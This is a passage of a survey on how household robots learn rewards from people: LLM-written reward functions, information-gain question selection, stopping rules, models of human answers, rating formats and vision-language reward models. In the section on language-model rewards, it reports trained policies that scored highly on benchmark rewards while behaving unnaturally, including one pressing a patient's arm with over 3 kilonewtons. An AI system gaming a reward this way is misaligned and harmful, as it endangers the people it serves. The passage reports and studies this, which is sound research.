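Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. The six who saw the coefficient had a 30% lower workload than the other five, and their rewards led to successful landings 63% of the time on average, compared with 20%.

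The researchers report both differences as statistically significant, but the groups were very small. One complete success and four complete failures would produce the reported average of 20% and standard error of 20 percentage points. Tuning was still laborious with the coefficient, as participants changed the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore went on to have a program learn the reward from the comparisons. This seems more practical for a home, because a user who has compared enough trajectories to check a reward has already given the robot evidence from which it could estimate the weights itself.

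### Rewards written by language models

A user who can't write a formula may still be able to describe the task in words. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to turn such descriptions into reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) traces the development of these systems and compares several of them under equal conditions.

Eureka, an early system, automates the trial and error people do by hand. A language model is given a description of the task and the code of the simulated world, and it writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a simulated robot with each one, scores the results and keeps the best. It then gives the model a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes an improved version. In one run on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight reward functions.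 The best led to success in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

Other systems change parts of this loop. Text2Reward accepts written comments from a person, and REvolve (2025) can use people's preferences to select rewards. RF-Agent (2025) searches a tree of possible revisions. RDA (2026) replaces the numerical score with a model's evaluation based on images of the robot.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six systems on simulated tasks that ranged from moving objects to caring for a patient. REvolve did best on most tasks, and the others performed similarly. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because most of the programs were weighted sums and the model was mainly adjusting their coefficients.

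Systems such as Eureka also need a score to pick the best reward. A benchmark provides one, but in a home nobody has written a formula for whether the robot did the task the way the user likes. Even on benchmarks, a high score did not guarantee good behaviour. Two of the researchers watched recordings and rated whether the robot had completed the task and whether it had done so naturally. Their completion ratings agreed fairly well with the benchmark on simple manipulation tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.36 on the care tasks.

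A robot tasked with scratching a patient's itch scored well by the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg. On a set of tasks for humanoid robots, nine of the 67 trained programs earned more than 75% of the available reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both involved in the research, but the force on the patient's arm was clearly dangerous.

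The two raters also agreed more closely on whether a robot had completed a task (0.83) than on whether it had done so naturally (0.54). A language model given only the name of the task has to guess what counts as natural, which people disagree about more than completion. The researchers suspect that the gap between score and natural behaviour will widen as systems improve unless naturalness becomes part of the goal.

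### What the user still has to check

Whoever writes the reward, the user has to see the resulting behaviour in more than one scene, including one where the preferred behaviour takes more time or effort. The careful user, for example, should watch what the robot does when the way round the laptop is long. The user should also compare a risky attempt with doing nothing, and look for side effects that the description did not mention. Neither a person nor a model can reliably judge some dangers from images. The force of a robot's touch is one of these, so it needs a sensor and a fixed limit.

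Users can make most of these checks without understanding the formula, but someone has to arrange the tests and turn a complaint into a better reward. Participants in the studies by Booth, He, Muslimani and their colleagues all had training in reinforcement learning or robotics, and many still struggled.

The best evidence about people without such training comes from Ratner and colleagues. They recruited participants from an online marketplace for small jobs and report only two requirements, residence in the United States and a good record on the site. These participants could set weights with sliders, and did so better when they worked on one scene at a time. The study did not test whether they could have chosen the features or described a preference of their own.

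The comparison of language-model systems doesn't show how well novices would do either, because it used an automated version of REvolve without human preferences. Studies with novices are hard to run because, as Muslimani and colleagues note, most tools for reward design, including those based on language models, have to train a robot after each change, which takes too long for a participant waiting to see the result.

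## How does a robot choose a question worth asking?

A robot learns most from a question when it cannot predict the answer and the user can answer easily. A question that is hard for the user to answer can waste their time, even if the robot cannot predict the answer. One well-known method of choosing questions gives its highest score to a question from which the robot learns nothing.

### How much one answer can reveal

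To answer a preference query, the user only has to pick the best of the trajectories shown. Bıyık points out that each answer reveals little compared with a demonstration, which shows what a person does at every moment, so he has the robot choose its questions carefully.

Information theory measures what an answer reveals in *bits*. The uncertainty, or *entropy*, of something with several possible outcomes is

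H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, while a toss that comes up heads 90% of the time has only 0.47 bits. The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of the robot's belief about the weights.

A robot's uncertainty about the answer to a question limits how much it can learn about the weights from that answer. A choice between two options has two possible outcomes, so it yields at most 1 bit. Ten such answers yield at most 10 bits, enough to single out one of 1,024 equally likely candidates. Picking the best of four trajectories could yield up to 2 bits, but the user would have to watch twice as many trajectories.

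Real answers usually give less than the maximum information because people don't always pick the option that suits them best. In the coffee example, the robot starts out thinking the user is equally likely to be careful or hurried, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. It shows the user paths A and B. With β = 1, a careful user picks B with probability 0.88 and a hurried user with probability 0.27. The robot's belief that the user is careful rises from 0.50 to 0.77 if the user picks B and falls to 0.14 if the user picks A, so some uncertainty remains either way.

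### From a belief to a question

To choose and use questions, Bıyık and colleagues have the robot repeat five steps:

1. Represent the belief as a random sample of possible weights.
2. Generate candidate pairs of trajectories.
3. Score each pair by how useful the answer would be, using the sampled weights to predict it.
4. Show the user the pair with the highest score.
5. Update the belief with Bayes' rule and start again.

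To save time when comparing scoring rules, the researchers generated 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and calculated each trajectory's features in advance, so the robot only had to score the pairs.

When choosing a question, the robot considers only the next answer. Planning a whole series of questions, each depending on the answers before it, is NP-hard, which means no known method solves large cases in a reasonable time.

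### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

The scoring rule in step 3 decides what the user sees. Sadigh and colleagues used a rule called *volume removal* in 2017. Partway through each Bayesian update, before the robot rescales the candidates' probabilities, they add up to less than 1. Volume removal scores a question by how much of the total the answer will remove on average:

score = Σ p(1 − p) = 1 − Σ p²

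Here p is the probability the robot assigns to each answer. For paths A and B, the robot assigns B a probability of 0.575, the average of 0.88 and 0.27, and A a probability of 0.425. The score is 1 − 0.575² − 0.425² = 0.489.

Now suppose the robot shows path A twice. The user has to choose at random, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. The score is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, which is higher than the useful question's score, even though the robot learns nothing from the answer.

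No question with two options can score higher. If p is the probability of the first answer, the formula becomes

2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)²

A square is never negative, so the score cannot exceed ½, and it reaches ½ when p = ½. Two identical options always give p = ½, whatever the user's weights are. Bıyık and colleagues prove the same result for any number of identical options. With two identical options, the answer halves the probability of every candidate, and rescaling then restores the old belief.

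Forbidding identical options isn't enough, because a person may not be able to tell nearly identical ones apart either. Suppose an autonomous car has learned only that its passenger wants to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 mph is better would be ideal if the passenger could tell the difference, because the answer would rule out half the range.

### Subtracting the user's own uncertainty

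Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed scoring questions by information gain instead. The score can be written in a form that shows why it leads to easier questions:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's weights w, averaged over the robot's belief about w. The second term is high when the user would find the options hard to tell apart.

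For paths A and B, the robot's uncertainty is 0.98 bits. The careful user's uncertainty is 0.53 bits and the hurried user's is 0.84 bits, which average 0.68. The information gain is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. When both options are path A, the robot's uncertainty and the users' average uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

| Paths shown | Careful user picks the second | Hurried user picks the second | Volume removal | Information gain |
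|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.489 | 0.30 bits |
| A and C | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.494 | 0.09 bits |
| A and A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 bits |

Volume removal ranks these three questions in exactly the wrong order. The compromise path C is so similar to path A that neither user can choose confidently. This lowers the information gain but slightly raises the volume removal score.

The result depends on the rationality coefficient β. If β were 3, the users would answer more consistently and the question about A and B would yield 0.85 bits. A robot that assumes the wrong β will therefore misjudge how informative its questions are, as well as what the answers mean.

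### Do people find these questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot arm. In each task, a participant answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the options apart.

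Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. They also saw fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, though this difference was significant only in the two simulated tasks. At the end of those two tasks, participants compared trajectories based on the rewards learned with each rule, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

The researchers had participants rank plain-language descriptions of the features before answering any questions, to encourage consistent answers. A user at home who has never thought about the features might find the same questions harder.

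The evidence that a robot learns faster when it chooses questions by information gain comes from simulated users. In 100 runs on each of four tasks, the robot's estimates came closer to the true reward weights with the same number of questions, and the users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The users chose their answers according to the same model that the robot used to interpret them.

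### Letting the user answer "about equal"

People who see little difference between two trajectories could say so instead of guessing. Bıyık and colleagues model this answer with a threshold δ (delta), the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. With β = 1, the probability of picking the first trajectory becomes

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two trajectories. The formula for the second trajectory swaps R₁ and R₂, and "about equal" takes the remaining probability. With δ = 0 it never occurs, and the formula reduces to the ordinary model.

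With δ = 1, the careful user picks path B over path A with probability 0.73, picks A with probability 0.05 and otherwise answers "about equal". The hurried user picks B with probability 0.12 and A with probability 0.50. The question now yields 0.35 bits instead of 0.30, because "about equal" is slight evidence that the user is the hurried one, who cares less about the difference. The extra answer also corrects volume removal in this example, which now gives A and B a higher score (0.654) than two identical paths (0.642).

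In simulations, the "about equal" option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning with both scoring rules, though information gain was still the better of the two. The option also helped when the robot had to estimate each user's δ. The studies with people did not offer this option, so they don't show how often real users would choose it, or whether some would choose it just to finish sooner.

### When to stop asking

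Each answer usually leaves less to learn, while the next question takes as much of the user's time as the last. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a cost from the information gain and stop when even the best question has a negative balance:

stop if the highest value of (information gain − cost) is below 0

Suppose a designer decides that a question must yield at least 0.01 bits for each second of the user's time. The question about A and B takes 16 seconds, so it must yield at least 0.16 bits. The first time, it would yield 0.30 bits, so the robot asks. If the user picks B, asking again would yield 0.23 bits, which is still enough. After a second B, asking a third time would yield only 0.11 bits, so the robot stops.

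The researchers prove that this rule is optimal on average. Several answers together never reveal more than the sum of what each would reveal alone, so if the best single question isn't worth asking, a series of questions isn't either. However, the argument holds only if the robot fixes the series in advance, not if it can decide after each answer whether to continue.

Suppose the user picks A the first time. Asking again would yield 0.14 bits, less than the cost, so under the rule, the robot stops. But there is a 35% chance that the user would now pick B, and a third question would then yield 0.27 bits. If the robot asked again, and asked a third time only if the user picked B, it would gain 0.24 bits on average at an average cost of 0.22. In this case, the rule makes the robot stop slightly too early.

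### Putting cost and information in the same unit

The stopping rule needs an exchange rate between information and time, but the value of 0.01 bits per second is arbitrary. A planning method in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) also needs a scale factor to compare the burden of a question with its information gain.

In their tests, Bıyık and colleagues estimated the burden of each question with a formula instead of measuring it in people. Their main formula gave lower values to pairs that differ mostly in one feature, because they assumed people find these easier to interpret. They set the formula's constant at the point where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested it on another 100. The robot stopped close to the best point by this measure, but a real user might have lost patience much earlier.

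The penalty for an interruption also depends on when it happens. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty is highest just after the robot asks a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages the robot from asking several in a row.

*Beyond Labels* (2026) proposes choosing the question with the most expected bits of information per unit of burden on the person, such as effort or response time. By this measure, a 0.09-bit question that takes 4 seconds is better than a 0.30-bit question that takes 16. The robot can rank questions this way without deciding how much effort or time a bit is worth, but it needs another rule to decide when to stop asking.

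The designer can instead measure the value of an answer in reward. Without asking, the robot takes path B and earns −3 on average. If it asks about A and B first and follows the answer, it earns −2.75. The question is worth 0.25 points per trip, or about 7.5 points over 30 trips, which the designer can compare with the user's annoyance at having to answer.

A question can give the robot information without being worth anything to the user. If the user picks B, asking the same question again would yield 0.23 bits. But even if the user then picked A, the robot's belief in "careful" would be 0.35, still above the one-third threshold below which it switches to path A. The robot would take path B after either answer, so asking again is worth nothing on its own.

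*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies this reasoning to a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. It can act on its own diagnosis or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 7.0 units for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. If that chance is 80%, the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act.

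The break-even point in that example is a 59% chance of being right. With a smaller penalty for asking, the point rises to 82%, and with a large enough penalty, the robot should never ask. The paper traces the idea to the decision theorist Ronald Howard's *value of information*. For a household robot, the difficulty is that somebody still has to decide how many points of reward to subtract for interrupting a particular user.

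### Finding better options to compare

A robot using a scoring rule can only choose from the pairs of trajectories it scores, and random trajectories may never show the trade-off that matters. The room can also limit what the robot can ask. Users with exposure weights of −1.1 and −3 want different paths only when the chair is beside the table. In the original coffee scene they want the same path, so a question comparing their best paths would show two identical options.

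*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) automates both parts of this search. It samples possible weights from the robot's belief, keeps a varied subset and plans the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search changes the scene, for example by moving objects on a table, to find the arrangement that produces the most informative pair. The user compares trajectories in an imagined scene, so nobody has to rearrange the real one.

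With ten simulated users, the correlation between learned and true rewards reached 0.979 in a task where an arm carries coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 in a delivery task. Both parts of the method contributed, but in the delivery task, random trajectories in random scenes did about as well.

The researchers then recruited 25 people aged 20 to 39 from a university campus to answer six questions per task. One competing method showed random trajectories in random scenes. The other started from the robot's current best estimate of the reward and added random variation. The table gives medians.

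| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and scenes | Current best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's most impressive-looking advantage, 0.97 against 0.75 on the tabletop, was not statistically significant, but its other advantages were. The tabletop comparison included a few outliers, possibly people who had not followed the instructions.

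The results also concern a goal that participants were given rather than their own, as in the study by Losey and colleagues. Tung and colleagues told them to avoid passing over electronics in the tabletop task and crossing asphalt roads in the delivery task, and chose the weights of the "true" reward to match. The method also needs a lot of computing, because it searches through trajectories for every scene it considers.

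### Aiming questions at what the user neglected

Even with a good scoring rule, a robot can waste questions if the user's demonstrations have left it confident that a neglected feature doesn't matter, because it will then give questions about that feature low scores.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues correct the robot's belief before the first question. They keep what the robot inferred from the demonstrations about the features the user controlled well and discard what it inferred about the neglected ones. They set the expected weight to zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by information gain asks about those.

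The robot also tells the user which features to focus on when comparing the two trajectories. It assumes the user will ignore the others, so it sets their β to zero for that answer. If the trajectories don't differ in the named features, the question gives no information under this model.

In simulation, correcting the belief improved on standard information gain by up to 30.8% when the robot asked few questions. In the study with people, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more than either alone. The explanation works only if people follow it. A user who is told to think about the laptop may still reject a path because the cup tilts, and the robot would then misinterpret the answer.

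### Showing the user that the robot is learning

Questions that are informative for the robot can make it look as if it has learned nothing. Information gain favours pairs that the robot's current estimate scores about equally, because the robot can't predict which one the user will pick. It also favours options with very different features, so that the user can tell them apart. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the options therefore tend towards a reward of zero as the estimate improves. The robot's estimate of what the user wants may be almost exact while it still shows several mediocre trajectories.

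Their alternative, CMA-ES-IG, samples trajectories around the ones the user has ranked highly. It groups the samples into clusters and shows the user the centre of each, so the options stay distinct as they improve from round to round. In tests, people taught a robot arm to hand over objects and a small social robot to make expressive gestures. The researchers report that non-expert users preferred CMA-ES-IG to the competing methods.

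For a household robot, visible progress may matter as much as a few extra bits of information, because a user who sees no progress may stop answering. But the robot's final behaviour doesn't have to come from its last question. A robot that uses information gain could occasionally perform its current best trajectory, without asking anything, to show the user what it has learned.

### Questions for larger reward models

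The methods so far mostly learn a handful of weights for features chosen in advance. A neural network can learn a more complicated reward directly from the robot's state, but it may have thousands of adjustable numbers. To calculate information gain, the robot needs many plausible versions of the network to find where their predictions differ, and training each version separately is slow.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the differences between versions to a few directions:

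θ = Az + θ*

θ (theta) is the full list of numbers in the network, θ* is a starting version, and z is a much shorter list that the robot learns. The fixed matrix A translates changes in z into changes in the whole network. In the main experiments, the network had two inner layers of 64 units, with 4,096 connections between those layers alone, while z had 200 entries. An *extended Kalman filter*, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, adjusts the belief about z after each answer without going back over the earlier ones.

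The researchers gave each method 60 questions on 12 simulated control tasks. On average, their method predicted preferences as well as or better than four competing methods, and it ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks. Of the three rules for scoring questions, only information gain did at least as well as random questions with all five methods.

A program generated the answers in these main experiments. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from many people recruited online, none of the methods predicted those answers well. They attribute this to differences between the people, since their method is designed to learn one person's preferences. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that the method would work well with one real person's answers.

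A flexible reward can also require far too many questions. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study assistive robots such as exoskeletons, which support a person's movements. These robots can't calculate the features in advance, because effects such as the effort of walking depend on the wearer's body. The robot has to try each setting on the person to learn what the setting does to them and how much they like the result.

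They tested three ways of choosing settings on 30 simulated users with eight relevant outcomes. To predict preferences with an error of 10%, the robot needed an estimated 958 comparisons when it chose at random and 563 when it used information gain. It needed 413 with a third rule, which looked one step ahead at how a trial would help with other close comparisons. At two minutes each, 413 comparisons would take nearly 14 hours.

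Much of this effort went into distinguishing outcomes that the user liked almost equally. When the test left out the closest comparisons, the look-ahead rule reached the same error after about 50 questions. A user who hardly notices these differences has little reason to spend hours answering questions about them.

Information gain also lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and in the largest case it needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it led the robot to ask about unfamiliar regions where the possible rewards differed only because data was so scarce. A simple weighted sum did not solve the problem, because it never reached the 10% target for these users, whose rewards were not weighted sums. The researchers have not yet tried the method on people.

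## How reliable are the answers, and can a pretrained model answer for the user?

As with demonstrations, answers that are always wrong in the same direction mislead a robot more than random errors do. A pretrained model can replace the user for some judgements about whether a task went well, but it has no information about a particular user's tastes.

### Slips, inattention and fatigue

People make more mistakes when two options look alike, which is why choosing questions by information gain favours pairs that are easy to tell apart. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for these mistakes, and they tend to cancel out over many questions.

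Errors caused by inattention don't average out over repeated questions. Suppose the careful user watches only how quickly the coffee arrives and overlooks the laptop. Path A then looks better to the user every time, and three such answers lower the robot's estimated probability that the user is careful from 0.50 to below 0.01. The robot can't detect the mistake from the answers alone, because an attentive user in a hurry would give the same ones. Telling the user which feature to look at, as Merker and colleagues did, reduces the risk.

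Fatigue makes answers less consistent. If it lowers a careful user's β from 1 to 0.25, the user picks B over A only 62% of the time, down from 88%. A mistaken choice of A should then lower the belief in "careful" from 0.50 to 0.40, but a robot that still assumes β = 1 lowers it to 0.14. Larger reward models may require long sessions. Zhou and Biyik point out that learning one can take thousands of comparisons, often too many to ask of a person.

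### When people do not add up the rewards

Even an alert user may not judge options the way the robot assumes. Most methods assume that people prefer the option with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this poorly describes how people compare short clips, which many systems show instead of whole trajectories.

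Suppose the robot is five steps from the table and each step costs 1 point. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the table, and another shows two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose at random. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible behaviour under the user's true reward. (The regret of a learned reward, by contrast, is what the user loses when the robot acts on it.) If chance plays no part in the task, the formula is

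regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward the robot could still earn from a given situation.

| Clip | V(start) | Sum of rewards | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the table | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the table | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The probability of choosing the first clip is then

P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂))

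which gives 98% in this example. A robot that assumes people add up rewards would have to explain such a consistent preference in some other way, perhaps by concluding that the user likes one side of the room.

The two models make the same predictions for trajectories that start in the same place and run until the task ends, provided the task involves no randomness, so comparisons between the complete coffee paths are unaffected. Their predictions can differ when clips stop midway. Knox and colleagues give the example of one car that is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another that scrapes the wall but avoids a worse crash. Only the second car has lost reward for hitting the wall, so the usual model predicts a preference for the first.

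Adding up rewards can also leave the robot with the wrong goal, however many answers it gets. If each step added 1 point instead of subtracting 1, the totals of two equally long clips would rise by the same amount and the predicted answers would stay the same. But a robot that gains a point per step has a reason never to reach the table. Under the regret model, the answers would change because the best behaviour has changed. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers under the regret model are enough to find a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, a guarantee the usual model lacks. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the clips that people rank highest show the best action in each situation.

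To test the idea, the researchers recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination. It lost 50 for hitting a sheep and 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Participants learned these values as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants.

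The regret model predicted the answers better. Its prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means it typically gave people's actual answers a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% and 50%, so much of what people chose remained unexplained. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led the van to behave nearly optimally. The regret model did so more often with 18 to 90 answers, and a household robot would also have only a small number of answers to learn from.

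However, the regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour, which they are less likely to do in an unfamiliar task. It also requires the robot to work out the best behaviour for every reward it considers, which is much more work than adding up the rewards in a clip. The participants also judged the clips by a reward they had been given, not by their own wishes.

### How the question changes the answer

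If people don't answer in the way the robot assumes, a designer can change the assumption or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach in a similar delivery task. In one experiment they changed only the question. People who were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" judged significantly more by summed reward than people who were asked which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected better decision-making was meant to make people judge more by regret, but it had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people.

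In a version of the task with random jumps between tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw people's attention to the outcome. The question instead made people judge significantly more by the quality of the decisions. Designers therefore have to test the wording of a question on people before they choose a formula for interpreting the answers.

Training people to calculate summed reward or regret brought their answers closer to the matching preference model, but the effect carried over to a new task only in the summed-reward group. The regret group said they found it harder to stay focused, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the calculation had tired them. Training people to use regret may not be worth the effort, because untrained people already judged more by regret than by summed reward.

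### Comparisons, thumbs and grades

The form of an answer limits how much information it can give. The preference queries described so far mostly ask for a *pairwise choice*. In a *graded choice*, the user also indicates how much better one trajectory is. With a *binary rating*, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the user judges one trajectory at a time, and with a *graded rating*, the user places it on a scale. The table gives the maximum information per answer, which users provide only if they choose all the options equally often and make no errors.

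| Format | Trajectories to watch | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2 | 1 bit |
| Graded choice, 5 levels | 2 | 2.3 bits |
| Binary rating | 1 | 1 bit |
| Graded rating, 4 levels | 1 | 2 bits |
| Graded rating, 12 levels | 1 | 3.6 bits |

Ratings also let the user reject both options if the robot shows two bad ways of carrying the coffee. In a pairwise choice, the user can at most say that they are equally good. But two trajectories with the same rating may still differ in a way that the user would notice when comparing them side by side.

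Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, developed a method called R4 that learns from graded ratings. An earlier method by White and others (2024) divides the range of possible rewards into fixed bands, one for each grade, and pushes every trajectory with the same grade towards the middle of its band. R4 uses only the order of the grades. It repeatedly takes one trajectory from each grade, ranks them by the reward it has learned so far, and compares its ranks with the user's grades:

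error = average of (predicted rank − grade)²

If the user gave three trajectories the grades 1, 2 and 0 and the program ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the error is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. The program then adjusts the reward to reduce the error. It doesn't need fixed bands, so the user can add a grade or merge two partway through. This is useful because people's standards shift. An attempt that seems good when the robot can barely do the task may seem poor a week later.

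Eight people tried the method. Each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated tasks, a reaching arm and a hopping robot. They could choose how many grades to use, and chose between four and 12. Some gave a grade to only one trajectory, so the ratings contained less information than the table allows. They also often gave different grades to trajectories that the benchmark's own reward scored about the same. Robots trained with R4 still learned significantly faster and reached higher scores than those trained with the earlier method.

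Participants rated their overall workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The study had no group that made pairwise choices, so this doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues cite White and others for the finding that people found rating less mentally demanding, and Wilde and others (2021) for the finding that graded choices teach a robot more than plain ones. They measured success by the benchmark's reward, which can't show whether R4 captured what the eight people wanted when their opinion differed from the benchmark.

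### Feedback on request or by choice

The quality of an answer may also depend on who decides when to give it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) examined this at the German Aerospace Center in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first searched for publications from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from human feedback. Of 199 records, they kept the 20 that involved real participants and measured effects on both the robot and the person.

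Ten of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 people. Five were larger, but their participants did not represent the intended users. Only one study measured whether people felt safe near the robot, and only one measured trust. A 2025 review that Kharyal and colleagues cite found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on anyone other than the researchers themselves.

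In the experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, people sorted objects in a virtual workshop for up to 15 minutes while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates. They were asked whether the robot had kept enough distance from others, and answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one group, 21 people saw the question after every third crate that the robot took to a conveyor belt. The other 23 people could open the question whenever they liked. Afterwards, everyone filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt.

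| Result | Robot asked | User chose when |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs-up per unit of perceived safety | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |

The last row shows the main finding. People who felt safer gave noticeably more positive feedback when they chose when to give it, but positive feedback was almost unrelated to how safe people felt when the robot asked for it. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on a logarithmic scale (95% credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so the effect is probably real but could be slight or large.

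The group that the robot asked gave more answers, an average of 9.22 per person compared with 5.24 in the other group, but the extra answers may have added little information. If 93% of answers are positive, as in the group that was asked, each one can reveal at most 0.37 bits. At the other group's 78%, the limit is 0.76 bits. The answers therefore yield at most about 3.4 bits per person in the group that was asked and 4.0 in the other. The researchers found no credible difference in workload between the groups, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

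Two features of the design favoured positive answers when the robot asked. The question appeared just after the robot had successfully finished a delivery, when an uncomfortable moment might already have passed. The robot also always stopped before a collision, so in a sense it always kept enough distance. A better-timed question about comfort might have worked much better.

Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that people who chose the moment responded more to the robot coming close, but the interval for this effect includes zero, and the published estimates seem to show the opposite. The robot didn't learn from the feedback, so the experiment shows how well answers matched people's feelings but not whether learning from them would have improved the robot. The participants worked at the institute and were 33 years old on average.

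The result is a reason for a household robot to always offer a simple way to complain, even if it also asks questions. A thumbs-up in reply to a routine question shouldn't count as strong evidence that the user feels comfortable, and neither should silence. The researchers had to exclude four people who gave no feedback, but a robot at home can't exclude its own user. When something might have bothered the user, the robot should ask soon afterwards how they felt about it.

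### How pretrained models judge a robot

If a computer could judge the trajectories, the user wouldn't have to answer most of the questions. A *vision-language model* is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Given a video of a robot and a description of the task, it can estimate whether the robot succeeded or which of two attempts was better. Researchers have also trained models specifically to judge robots. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods of both types. Depending on the method, the output is a probability of success, a percentage of progress, a preference between attempts or an estimate of the reward still to come.

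A robot can use these judgements to choose what to do, by generating several possible actions and carrying out the one with the highest score. It can also practise by reinforcement learning with the score as its reward, or stop when a model predicts failure. Developers can use the scores to remove bad examples from training data. RL-VLM-F has a vision-language model compare pairs of attempts, as a user would, and trains a reward function on its answers.

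Since most robot videos come without scores, developers often create them automatically. ReWiND (2025) learns from successful demonstrations in which the score rises steadily from start to finish, so a frame halfway through gets 0.5. It also learns to give a score of 0 to artificial failures, which its developers make by shuffling or altering the successful videos. For a video of T frames, training reduces the sum of

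(rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²

where rₜ is the predicted score for frame t of the real video and rₜ⁻ is the score for the same frame of the altered one. The method teaches the model what a task looks like as it advances. But nothing in the successful videos teaches it to lower the score when the robot knocks over a bowl on the way.

### Accuracy and the shortage of bad behaviour

In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested ReWiND, GVL and Dopamine on videos of real robots. GVL used GPT-5, a general model from 2025, to analyse and score the frames. Dopamine (2025) was a vision-language model further trained on estimates of task progress. Human evaluators had scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each system ranked two attempts at the same task in the same order as the evaluator.

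The three systems agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking up and placing objects. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for turning objects and pouring, and 52–62% for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. If the errors were random, an answer that is right 77% of the time would carry at most 0.22 bits of information, and one that is right 62% of the time at most 0.04. A robot would then need about five answers on tool use to learn as much as from one on picking and placing.

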